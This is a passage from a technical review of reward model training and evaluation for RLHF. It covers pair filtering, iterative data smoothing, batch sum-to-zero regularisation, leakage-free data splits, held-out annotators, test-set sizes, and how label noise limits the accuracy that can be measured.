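The choice of generator also matters. The margin between two responses grows faster with N when more of the generator's output falls between them in quality, so Pukdee and colleagues advise shaping the output to fill the quality gaps that matter for the task. They tested this at N = 4 by making responses in chosen score bands more or less frequent. For safety data, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. For school mathematics problems, they had recommended plenty of near-correct answers, but accuracy rose when they removed medium-scoring ones.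 Their explanation is that most of the generator's answers already scored about as high as the correct answers in the test set, so the near misses were not in the medium band. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and their advice for reasoning tasks still needs a separate test.

### Filtering pairs and searching for errors

A developer who has a large dataset can choose which pairs to keep. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train a first reward model on the whole dataset, rank the pairs by the absolute difference between the two responses' scores, and retrain on the pairs with large differences. They argue that a single label can't distinguish a 60% preference from a 99% preference, so the loss on the sample is closest to the loss under the true preference rates when preferences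 are strong. Labelling each pair many times would also solve this problem, but it takes 97 labels per pair to estimate an even preference to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The score difference carries information about the labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest score differences, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half, and it agreed with the original labels 83% of the time.

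Their derivation is weaker because it treats the preference probability p and the score difference as independent, although they compute p from the score difference. Without that assumption, a pair with equal scores contributes nothing to the discrepancy they want to reduce, because its loss is the same whichever response won. The contribution is largest when the difference is about 1.3. They report that filtering improved the policies trained afterwards and what they call calibrated accuracy. But calibrated accuracy is a function of the model's own score differences, so training on widely separated pairs would tend to increase it anyway. Because the filter uses the absolute difference, it also keeps any pair where the first model scores the rejected response much higher. Filtering can reduce the estimation error from noisy labels, but it requires a second training run and removes the close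 comparisons from which a model learns fine distinctions.

The opposite policy is to send annotators the pairs that the current model probably gets wrong. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts, with a language model supplying the "true" labels. The models' average prediction was right on 92.0% of the tenth of new pairs where they agreed most, and on 59.4% of the tenth where they disagreed most. Labeling pairs from the second group would therefore uncover far more mistakes.

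Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models to write pairs that cause disagreement. They flagged pairs whose disagreement was above a threshold that about 10% of pairs from untrained models exceed. Of the pairs the trained models wrote, 9.6% were both flagged and errors, compared with 4.4% for the untrained models. But a flagged pair was less likely to be an error if it came from the trained models, at about 30% compared with the roughly 44% implied by the untrained models' figures. If annotation is the main cost, generating many ordinary pairs and labelling those with the most disagreement seems the better use of money. Formenti and colleagues did not test whether retraining on the errors improves the model.

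### One score per response or one probability per pair

Unlike a reward model, a general preference model takes both responses at once and returns the probability that one beats the other, and these probabilities need not come from scores. Formenti and colleagues use a small calculation to show how much more data this extra freedom requires.

Take K responses to one prompt, with n labels for every pair, and suppose that the true probability that response i beats response j is ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ. This is a linear stand-in for the Bradley–Terry formula. The unrestricted estimate for a pair is the observed win rate, which uses only that pair's n labels. The estimated reward of a response averages its results against all K − 1 others, so a comparison of i with any third response helps to place i relative to j. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

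√(ln(K(K−1)/δ) / 2n) for the unrestricted estimate, and

√(2(K−1) ln(2K/δ) / nK²) for the scores.

For 20 responses, 50 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, these limits are 0.30 and 0.11. Their ratio grows in proportion to √K. Computing the standard errors directly shows that the actual errors also differ, which the upper bounds alone would not show. When preferences are nearly even, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points for the unrestricted estimate and 2.2 for the score-based one.

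Real systems fall between these extremes. A neural preference model also pools some information, because it shares its weights across pairs. A typical preference dataset has only two responses per prompt, so there is no third response to learn from, and any pooling happens through features shared by responses to different prompts.

However, scores cannot represent a cycle. In the earlier example, every predicted probability was still off by 20 points even with unlimited labels spread evenly over the pairs. With six labels per pair, an unrestricted estimate already has a smaller typical error. Using scores thus reduces estimation error but introduces some misspecification, which is worthwhile when labels are few and cycles are rare.

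### Stopping after one pass

Once the developer has the comparison pairs, the easiest way to protect against overfitting is to train on each pair only once. Zhu and colleagues trace this practice to InstructGPT and partially explain why it works.

Suppose every response has its own free score and all scores start equal. After one gradient step, each score changes in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses, so a response that annotators rarely compared cannot move far from its starting score. In the three-response example, the difference is about +460 for response 1, about −460 for response 2, and either +1 or −1 for response 3. Response 1 therefore ranks first regardless of response 3's single label, whereas training to convergence would have put response 3 first 27% of the time.

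The same property makes the scores crude. A response that won 550 of 1,000 comparisons has a net total of 100, so it scores higher than a response that won all 50 of its comparisons. Early stopping removes much of the estimation error but introduces a different error, because the scores partly reflect how often annotators saw a response. A full pass over a real dataset also takes many gradient steps, and how far the weights move depends on the learning rate as well as the number of passes. The theorem explains the direction of the effect, but not why one pass should be the right amount.

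When annotators rank several responses at once, a single pass over the resulting pairs can train the model on the same response repeatedly. A ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. If the developer shuffles all the pairs together, one pass updates the model on each response eight times, and one misjudged response can make eight labels wrong. Zhu and colleagues write the loss for rankings as a sum over all the pairs from one prompt. Keeping those pairs in the same batch gives every response one combined update per pass. It also saves computation, since the network processes nine responses instead of 72.

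### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues wanted to train for longer without fitting the noise. Their method changes the labels as well as the model. Write yᵢ for the label of pair i, which starts at 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did, and pᵢ for the model's current probability that the first response wins. Each round has two steps:

1. Update the reward model by gradient descent on the log loss, with step size α and the current labels.
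2. Replace each label yᵢ by (1 − β)yᵢ + βpᵢ, where β is between 0 and 1.

Suppose an annotator happened to pick the worse response, so that yᵢ = 1, but the model has learned enough from other pairs to give pᵢ = 0.3. With β = 0.7, the value in their language model experiments, the label drops to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. If the model's prediction stays the same, the label drops to 0.36 after the next round. The pair still pushes the model the wrong way, but with less than a tenth of its original force, because the push is proportional to yᵢ − pᵢ, which has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.06. A correct label with pᵢ = 0.9 drops only to 0.93 in the first round.

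Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect to the relative speeds of the two updates. If a pair has many labels, its scores move quickly and reach the observed win rate before the labels change much, whereas if it has few, the labels drift towards the model's initial prediction of even odds before the scores have moved.

For a linear reward head, one can say precisely where the process ends. Write w for the weights and dᵢ for the difference between the two responses' features. With small steps, each round changes w by α times the average of (yᵢ − pᵢ)dᵢ and changes yᵢ by β(pᵢ − yᵢ). These changes offset each other, so that β times the total movement of w always equals α times the average of (original label − current label)dᵢ. Training stops when the labels meet the predictions. If w started at zero, it then satisfies

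βw = α × average of (original label − pᵢ)dᵢ,

which is the condition for minimising the log loss on the original labels plus a penalty of (β/2α)|w|². In this setting, iterative data smoothing is the same as ordinary L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights.

In the three-response example, setting β/α to 0.1, the ratio of the step sizes in Zhu and colleagues' simulation, shrinks the fitted lead of response 1 over response 2 from 1 to 0.80. Response 3 stays within 0.01 of zero, about 0.4 below response 1, whether it won or lost its labeled comparison. The shrinkage in response 1's lead remains however many labels the developer collects, unless β/α also falls.

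Zhu and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion, that with unlimited data the process has a fixed point only when all rewards are equal. In their proof, they move the labels of lost comparisons towards 1 − p, but in their printed algorithm they move them towards p. Under the printed rule, any set of rewards is a fixed point once the labels match the predictions.

In the experiment described earlier, with labels from a 6-billion-parameter oracle, the ordinary reward model overfitted after one or two passes over the data. With smoothing, the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. Zhu and colleagues then trained a policy against the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each method. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model began to lose true reward after a few thousand steps, while the true reward of the policy trained on the smoothed model kept rising. On a second dataset,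 of summaries, the two reward models differed little in loss or accuracy, but the policies differed clearly in true reward.

Part of the improvement may come from early stopping, because Zhu and colleagues restored the best checkpoint on a large validation set at the end of each round in case a bad round of relabelling had damaged the model. Their two-speed theorem requires β times the number of rounds to be much less than 1, and with β = 0.7 a single round breaks that condition. They compared smoothing with the ordinary fit, and in simulation with pessimism, but not with L2 regularisation. A developer might reasonably try L2 regularisation first, since it has one setting to tune and no labels to rewrite. Both methods reduce estimation error from noisy labels and rare comparisons, but both can also erase the effect of a correct label that is the only evidence about an unusual kind of response.

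### Batch sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong and colleagues attribute the problem to the size of the scores. A reward model computes a hidden state h, a vector, from the prompt and response, and its final layer has a weight vector w. The score is w·h, which equals |w| × |h| × the cosine of the angle between them. The log loss falls whenever the winner's lead over the loser grows. In their runs |w| stayed close to its starting value of 1, so the lead had to come from the difference between the two responses' hidden states, which could either point more directly along w or get longer. The average length of that difference increased during training, with a growing tail of very large values. The hidden states' lengths changed on unfamiliar prompts and responses, and Hong and colleagues argue that this makes those scores unreliable.

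Their remedy adds a term to the loss on each batch of B pairs:

log loss + λ × (average score of all 2B responses in the batch)².

They describe this term as penalising extreme individual scores, and the gradient they print for it is proportional to each response's own score. But the gradient of the formula above depends only on the batch average, so it is the same for every response in the batch. A batch with one score of +50, one of −50 and the rest at zero incurs no penalty.

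Let s be the mean of the two scores for a prompt. Averaged over random batches, the penalty is λ times the square of the overall mean of s, plus λ/B times the variance of s between prompts. It therefore discourages the model from scoring some prompts higher than others, a difference that comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined. It does not directly limit how far a winner's score exceeds a loser's. Hong and colleagues measured a much narrower spread of hidden-state lengths with the penalty, so it evidently also affects the network indirectly, but their explanation does not account for this effect.

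With another reward model as the oracle, the penalty gave the best agreement with it on all four test sets, which differ in whether the prompts and the responding models are new. The researchers also tried a loss that pushes winners' scores above zero and losers' below it, which they expected to enlarge the hidden states further. It did worse than the ordinary loss. Dividing out the size of the scores altogether also did worse, so the size seems to carry some useful information.

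They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the penalty on a public set of about 80,000 pairs and compared it with the dataset developers' own released model. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups its pairs by difficulty, the penalty shifted accuracy from easy pairs to hard ones:

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (released model) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
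| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Hong and colleagues defend this trade-off by citing the benchmark's developers, who found that accuracy on hard pairs predicts the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly does. A different team trained the unpenalised model, so λ may not be the only difference between the first row and the others, but the three penalised models show the same trend among themselves.

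To test the effect on policies, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against 3-billion-parameter reward models. The oracle's score stopped rising about halfway through training with the ordinary reward model, but rose throughout with the penalised one. In a second run with the 8-billion-parameter reward models, they measured the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of a reference model and a correction removes the advantage of length. The win rate was 2.59% before this training, 8.41% with the ordinary reward model and 9.02% with the penalised one. The 7% gain they report is the relative difference between the last two figures, which differ by 0.6 percentage points. The average answer length was 2,180 with the ordinary reward model and 1,337 with the penalised one, so the penalised model produced a policy with about the same win rate and answers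 almost 40% shorter.

It is unclear why the penalty should help a policy. The training method, RLOO, scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt, so anything the reward model adds to all the scores for one prompt cancels out. The benefit must come from changes to the relative scores within a prompt, which the penalty affects only through the weights that all responses share. The penalty needs no extra labels and almost no computation, but it adds a setting to tune and makes the reward model somewhat less accurate on easy pairs. It does not correct a wrong assumption about how annotators choose, so any error it removes is estimation error, including error on responses unlike those in the training set.

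## Splitting the data so that the gap shows

A developer can tell whether a penalty or early stopping has reduced estimation error only by testing on pairs outside the training set. Developers usually get these pairs by shuffling the whole dataset and holding out a tenth of it. The prompts, responses, response-writing models and annotators in the held-out pairs may then all appear in training too. When they do, learning patterns specific to those prompts or annotators raises the reward model's score on the held-out pairs, and the train-test gap looks smaller than it would on new data.

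### What a random split lets through

Suppose annotators rank four responses to each prompt, which gives six pairs per prompt. If the developer holds out a random tenth of the pairs, the chance that the other five pairs from a test pair's prompt are also held out is about 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Almost every test pair therefore shares its prompt with a training pair. For some test pairs, the training labels also imply the answer. If the training set has A beating B and B beating C, any scores that fit both labels also put A above C, so testing on A and C only checks the fit to the training data.

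Leakage between the training and test sets shrinks the measured gap. As a simple approximation, if a share s of the test pairs behave like training pairs and the rest like new ones, the measured gap is (1 − s) times the true gap. For example, if accuracy is 90% on training pairs and 70% on new pairs, and s = 0.5, test accuracy is 80% and the measured gap is 10 points instead of 20.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, describes a leak that produced most of a published result. Kirin trained probes, small classifiers that read a frozen language model's hidden states, to predict which of two replies in HH-RLHF a person had preferred. In the first version of the paper, Kirin turned each pair into two rows with opposite labels, the difference between the replies' features and its negative, and then split the rows at random. A linear probe with no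 constant term that gets one of these rows right must also get the other right. The probe scored 84.5% with this split, but when Kirin split by pair, a probe of the same kind scored 61.5%.

Leakage can also lower a score. Another probe scored each reply separately, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training set, with the same conversation but the opposite label. The probe had learned features of the conversation, so it tended to give a test reply its partner's label. Its accuracy was 21.75%, far below chance, and rose to 54.9% when the data was split by pair. Kirin recommends splitting by the unit that generates the rows, then checking that no unit appears on both sides.

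Preference data is usually split by prompt. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning each prompt to the training or test set with a hash, a fixed function that turns the prompt's text into a number. A hash keeps each prompt in the same set when the dataset grows, whereas a shuffle with a fixed random seed rearranges everything, so a prompt from last month's test set can end up in this month's training set. Two wordings of the same question still get different hashes, so the developer should group near-duplicates first.

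The same work treats a surprisingly good result as a sign of trouble. On one of its datasets, a classifier separated two classes of captions almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other.) The classes came from different sources, and the AUC fell to 0.73 once the researchers gave both the same formatting. Preferred and rejected responses can also be easy to separate by source if a strong model wrote all the preferred ones and a weak model wrote all the rejected ones. Splitting by prompt does not expose this problem, because the same two models wrote the responses in both the training and test sets.

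Leaks also occur between datasets that different groups publish. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that widely used training sets contained prompts from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The Skywork developers cut the number of matches in their own set of about 80,000 pairs from 5,402 to 445, and the retrained models scored higher on the benchmark, perhaps because the removed pairs were of poor quality. Overlap makes a benchmark score hard to interpret, but it doesn't always inflate the score, because a shared prompt may come with different responses or an incorrect label.

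### New prompts and new response models

Hong and colleagues built four test sets that separate the effect of new prompts from that of new response models. They started from UltraFeedback, in which each prompt has four responses drawn from a pool of 17 language models. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward model to label every pair. For each of 51,200 prompts, they trained on one pair of responses and kept the other pair for the first test set. They used the remaining prompts for the second. For the other two, they had four new models (Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and a Mistral model) answer both groups of prompts.

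They report plain accuracy for the set with seen prompts and seen models, and Kendall's τ for the other three. Kendall's τ is the share of response pairs that the two reward models order the same way minus the share they order differently. Without ties, accuracy is therefore (1 + τ)/2, which puts all four sets on one scale. These are the results for the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit:

| Base model | Seen prompts, seen models | New prompts, seen models | Seen prompts, new models | Both new |
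|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

New prompts changed accuracy by less than a point, with a slight rise for the larger Qwen model. New response models lowered it by 4 to 6 points. The batch sum-to-zero penalty recovered at most 1.2 points when both the prompts and the response models were new. The 16.4% loss that Hong and colleagues report for the larger Qwen model is a relative fall in τ, which corresponds to about 6 points of accuracy.

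Part of the loss may arise because the new pairs are harder to order. The original 17 models range from Pythia-12B to GPT-4, while the four new ones are all small, so their responses are probably closer in quality. Close pairs are harder to order even for a model trained on similar ones, as Pukdee and colleagues' work on margins would predict. A control would be to train a reward model on the four new models' responses and test it on held-out responses from the same four. If it also scored about 79%, the loss would be due to harder pairs rather than poor generalisation. Hong and colleagues do not report such a control. Their results table also omits accuracy on the training pairs, so it shows how the four test sets differ but not the full train-test gap.

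The small effect of new prompts is also limited evidence of generalization, because the held-out prompts are a random sample from the same dataset. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used larger shifts, such as training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. It compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones produced by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the implicit reward of a response is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. On test data from the training source, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in 52.4% of the experiments. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in 95.2%. A developer who tested only on the training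 source would have seen no reason to prefer either.

Which type of reward model does better also depends on the kind of shift. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, but as well or better on mathematics and code.

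The choice of test set depends on how the reward model will be used. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that RLHF applies the reward model only to the policy's training prompts and to responses from the current policy, so accuracy on a benchmark with other prompts and responses may mislead. If the policy will train on the prompts that annotators saw, the closest of the four test sets is the one with seen prompts and new models. If it will train on other prompts, both the prompts and the models should be new. Responses from the policy itself partway through optimisation would be better still, although someone would have to label them.

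### Held-out annotators

Annotators differ in taste, so a reward model can also overfit to the people who labelled its data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI tested for this when it built InstructGPT. The researchers divided the annotators into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for held-out ones. (The appendix appears to swap the two labels, since it reports higher accuracy for the held-out annotators.) The drop of 2.8 points is modest, but the held-out annotators came from the same pool as the others, so the result is weak evidence about people with different backgrounds.

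PRISM, a more recent dataset, has about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who rated responses in their own conversations with language models. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 21,474 pairs from 1,113 of them and tested it on 5,402 pairs from 278 others. Accuracy was 64.0%. Raj gives no matching figure for new pairs from the training participants, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from unfamiliar annotators and how much from preferences that are hard to predict even for familiar ones. A developer could separate the two by also holding out some pairs from the training participants.

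*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) splits PRISM by participant too. Because participants wrote their own prompts, this largely separates the prompts as well. When many annotators judge the same prompts, the developer has to hold out both prompts and annotators. Holding out a random 20% of each leaves 64% of the labels for training, and only 4% have both a new prompt and a new annotator. The other 32% have only one of the two new and can serve as intermediate test sets.

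Results for "unseen users" are not always comparable. *LoRe* (2025) fits reward models to individual users, and each unseen user supplies a few labelled examples before the test. Its figures therefore measure how well the model adapts to a new person, whereas Raj's 64.0% involves no such adaptation.

### How many test pairs are enough

An accuracy p measured on n independent test pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. At 70% accuracy, the interval is ±2.8 points for 1,000 pairs and ±0.9 for 10,000. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses test sets of between 915 and 2,332 pairs from four public datasets, which would give ±3.0 to ±1.9 points at the same accuracy.

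Pairs that share a prompt are usually not independent. A model that misjudges one pair of answers to a tax question will probably misjudge other pairs for that question. Suppose each prompt has m pairs, and let ρ be the correlation between being right on one of them and being right on another. The variance of the number of correct judgments per prompt is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent pairs, and the standard error of the accuracy grows by the square root of that factor. For m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, or about 1.4.

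| Test pairs, at 70% accuracy | 95% interval if independent | With ten pairs per prompt and ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±3.9 points |
| 2,500 | ±1.8 points | ±2.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | ±1.2 points |

Extra pairs on the same prompts soon stop helping. At ρ = 0.1, 100 prompts can never give more information than 1,000 independent pairs, however many pairs each prompt has. Adding new prompts is therefore usually more useful.

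The same formula applies to annotators. Raj's test set has about 19 pairs per participant. Treating the pairs as independent gives an interval of ±1.3 points around 64.0%, but a within-participant correlation of 0.1 would widen it to about ±2.2. A cluster bootstrap gives an interval without requiring an estimate of ρ. It repeatedly draws participants at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs of each participant drawn, and recomputes the result. The spread of these results gives the interval. Raj uses this method with 4,000 draws for a different measure of error.

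Measuring a gap between two test sets takes more data than measuring accuracy on one, because both sets have sampling error. InstructGPT's gap between familiar and new annotators was 2.8 points. With accuracy near 70%, 2,100 independent pairs in each set would give only an even chance of a statistically significant result for a gap that size. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 4,200 pairs in each set.

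Comparing two reward models takes fewer pairs when both are tested on the same ones, since a pair that both get right or both get wrong doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. Kirin compared two small networks on the same 8,000 pairs. The interval was about ±1 point for each network's accuracy and ±0.7 for the difference. With two separate test sets of that size, the interval for the difference would have been about ±1.5.

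### Checkpoints, settings and a third set

These intervals assume that the test set played no part in producing the model. Suppose a developer tries ten settings with the same true accuracy, measures each on the same 1,000 test pairs, and reports the best result. If the ten sampling errors were independent, the reported accuracy would exceed the true accuracy by 2.2 points on average. This bias is the optimiser's curse, applied to choosing among reward models instead of responses. The bias is smaller in practice because measuring every setting on the same pairs makes the errors correlated. The intervals for Kirin's two networks imply a correlation of about 0.8, which would reduce the bias to about 1 point for ten settings and 1.7 for a hundred, and many published improvements are no larger than that.

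Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can also favour one that exploits a flaw in the test. The first version of Kirin's paper included a larger evaluator that read both replies together. Kirin tested it after each of five passes through the data, always with the preferred reply first. Accuracy peaked at 95.2% after the second pass and fell to 62.4% by the fifth, and the paper reported the peak. But the evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and this bias was strongest at the checkpoint Kirin chose. When Kirin tested each pair in both orders, accuracy was 64.7% after the second pass and 65.3% after the fifth, with no peak.

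The standard remedy for selection bias is a three-way split. The developer fits the weights on the training set, chooses checkpoints and settings using the validation set, and uses the test set once, after making every choice. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) is an early example of part of this practice, since for each model it evaluates the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, HelpSteer3 has 17,708 pairs for training, 1,771 for validation and 915 for testing. However, a third set would not have revealed Kirin's position bias if the preferred reply had always come first in that set too.

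A developer who adjusts a model after seeing its test result has turned the test set into a second validation set. Public benchmarks are prone to this. Hong and colleagues chose the penalty weight for their policy experiment after comparing three values on RM-Bench, so RM-Bench was validation data for that choice. Comparing only three values introduces little bias, and they judged the resulting policy on a different benchmark. When many teams consult a leaderboard during development, it is harder to know how many choices influenced the scores. About 70% of *RewardBench 2* (2025) consists of previously unseen prompts from language model users. This protects against earlier contamination and tuning, but only until developers start using the benchmark to select their models.

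The training, validation and test sets also all need to be separated from one another in the same way. If the validation set shares prompts with the training set, it will favour checkpoints that have overfitted to those prompts, and a test set with separate prompts will show the overfitting only after the checkpoint has been chosen. The same goes for response models. Someone with four unseen response models, as Hong and colleagues had, could use two for validation and keep the other two for the final test.

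## Measuring the model against noisy labels and against an oracle

Developers have to choose which metric to compute on clean test pairs, because accuracy, log loss and calibration error can rank the same reward models differently. All three compare a model with the annotators' labels, whereas excess loss compares it with the oracle. Calculating excess loss requires the true preference probabilities, which developers have only in experiments with an artificial oracle.

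### Four measures on the same pairs

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the annotator's preferred response has the higher score. It depends only on the order of the two scores, whereas log loss also depends on the difference between them.

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. For example, annotators should choose the favoured response in 80% of the pairs where the model gives it an 80% chance. Most pairs have only one label, so evaluators group pairs with similar predictions. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, sorts predictions into bins and takes the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Each pair is counted twice,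 once in each order, so the result doesn't depend on which response came first.

A calibrated model can still be useless. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies reward models for individual reasoning steps, points out that a predictor that always returns the average has a calibration error of zero. For preference pairs, the equivalent is a reward model that gives every response the same score. It always predicts 50%, which is correct on average, but it can't rank any two responses.

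Excess loss is the model's log loss minus the oracle's. If annotators prefer A to B with probability p and the model predicts q, the pair's excess loss is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the KL divergence between the two preference probabilities. For p = 0.70 and q = 0.88, it is about 0.12. It grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1, so a few extreme predictions can dominate the average. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, avoid this in their theory by capping the logarithm of the ratio between the true and predicted probabilities.

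Test labels alone cannot show how much of a model's log loss is excess over the oracle's. Suppose a model gives its favoured response a 70% chance in every pair and is right 70% of the time, which gives a log loss of 0.61. If annotators prefer that response 70% of the time in every pair, the model is perfect and its excess loss is zero. But annotators might instead be unanimous on every pair, and the model might order 30% of the pairs wrongly. The oracle's loss would then be close to zero, and nearly all of the 0.61 would be excess. With one label per pair, both cases give the same accuracy, log loss and calibration error. Comparing two reward models is easier, because subtracting their log losses on the same pairs cancels the oracle's loss.

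### Rising log loss at constant accuracy

Suppose that a reward model orders 70% of test pairs correctly and, for simplicity, that the two scores in every pair differ by the same amount. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes that difference but not the order within any pair.

| Score difference | Predicted chance for the favoured response | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
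|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 70% | 15 points | 0.66 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 70% | 18 points | 0.73 |
| 4 | 98% | 70% | 28 points | 1.22 |

When the score difference grows from 2 to 4, the loss on a correctly ordered pair falls from 0.13 to 0.02, but the loss on a misordered pair rises from 2.13 to 4.02. At a difference of 2, the model already has a higher log loss than a model that scores all responses equally, whose loss is 0.69. Longer training tends to widen score differences.

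Log loss can also improve while accuracy stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a classifier whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test item. Its log loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8, while its accuracy remains zero.

Growing overconfidence may explain both the rise in test loss that Zhu and colleagues saw after one or two passes through the data and the finding in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass sometimes raised accuracy. *RewardBench 2* lists the best model for each of eighteen combinations of base model and training data, and eight of those models were trained for two passes. But neither work gives loss and accuracy curves for the same runs, and the two works used different models and data.

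A developer can test for overconfidence by multiplying the scores by a single factor, chosen to minimise log loss on validation pairs. If the test loss then falls back to its lowest value from earlier in training, the extra training mainly inflated the scores. If it stays high, the model has also become worse at telling pairs apart. *WildReward* (2026) applies a similar correction to a reward model trained on users' conversations. It fits a factor and an offset on half of the normal-difficulty pairs in RM-Bench and reports a calibration error of 2.76% on the other half. This error is for the corrected probabilities, so the raw scores may have been on quite a different scale. The offset is also questionable for comparisons, because swapping the two responses should turn a probability of p into 1 − p, which happens only if the offset is zero.

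Accuracy and calibration often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both for three 32-billion-parameter models on the original RewardBench. Their accuracy was 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9%, and their calibration error was 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2%, respectively. The calibration error is for judging whether a response is bad, normal or good, not for predicting which of two responses annotators prefer.

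Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities as long as it puts responses in the right order. This holds for best-of-N, where any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the choice unchanged. It is less true of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight of the penalty. An overconfident reward model therefore pushes the policy further from the reference policy unless the developer rescales the scores or retunes the penalty.

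### The ceiling set by label noise

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators sometimes choose the response with the lower true reward, so some labels differ from the oracle's ranking. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how often this happens in a realistic simulation. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the oracle and labelled 300,000 pairs twice, first by always preferring the higher score and then by sampling from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of pairs, so the oracle would be about 66.4% accurate on the sampled labels. No reward model has a higher expected accuracy on new pairs of this kind.

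The ceiling is low because both responses in each pair came from the same language model and were often close in quality. If all the pairs had the same true reward difference, a flip rate of 33.6% would imply a difference of only 0.68. A dataset that pairs answers from strong models with answers from weak ones would have a higher ceiling.

Now take a reward model that agrees with the oracle on 80% of pairs. If its errors are independent of the flipped labels, its measured accuracy is

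0.8 × 0.664 + 0.2 × 0.336 = 59.8%.

A reward model matches a noisy label when both are right about the better response or both are wrong. Label noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. If labels are right two-thirds of the time and their errors are independent of the model's, a gain of 3 points in agreement with the oracle raises measured accuracy by only 1 point, so telling two models apart takes about nine times as many test pairs as it would with oracle labels.

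A reward model's errors are rarely independent of the label flips, because close pairs are hard for both annotators and reward models. If an annotator picks the response the oracle prefers with probability p, misordering that pair lowers the model's expected accuracy on it from p to 1 − p, a loss of 2p − 1. If annotators agree with the oracle 52% of the time on the close half of the pairs and 80.8% on the clear half, the ceiling is again 66.4%. A model that misorders 20% of all pairs would then score 65.6% if all its errors were on close pairs and 54.1% if they were all on clear ones.

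This weighting is partly an advantage, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses loses little true reward and likewise lowers accuracy on noisy labels only slightly. Agreement with the oracle counts every misordered pair equally, so it can make a model whose mistakes are mostly trivial look worse than it is.

Label noise also widens the train-test gap. A model that reproduces every sampled label has a training accuracy of 100%, but its expected accuracy on new pairs is at most 66.4%. The expected gap is therefore at least 33.6 points, even if the model orders every new pair as the oracle would. A large accuracy gap shows that the model has fitted noise in the training labels, but it does not measure how much this has worsened the model's scores for new responses.

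With human labels, the best possible accuracy is unknown, but a second label on each test pair gives a range for it. If two randomly chosen annotators agree on 70% of pairs, the best possible accuracy is between 70% and 82%. It is 70% if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and 82% if all pairs are equally noisy. A reward model with 69% accuracy is therefore between 1 and 13 points below the best possible.

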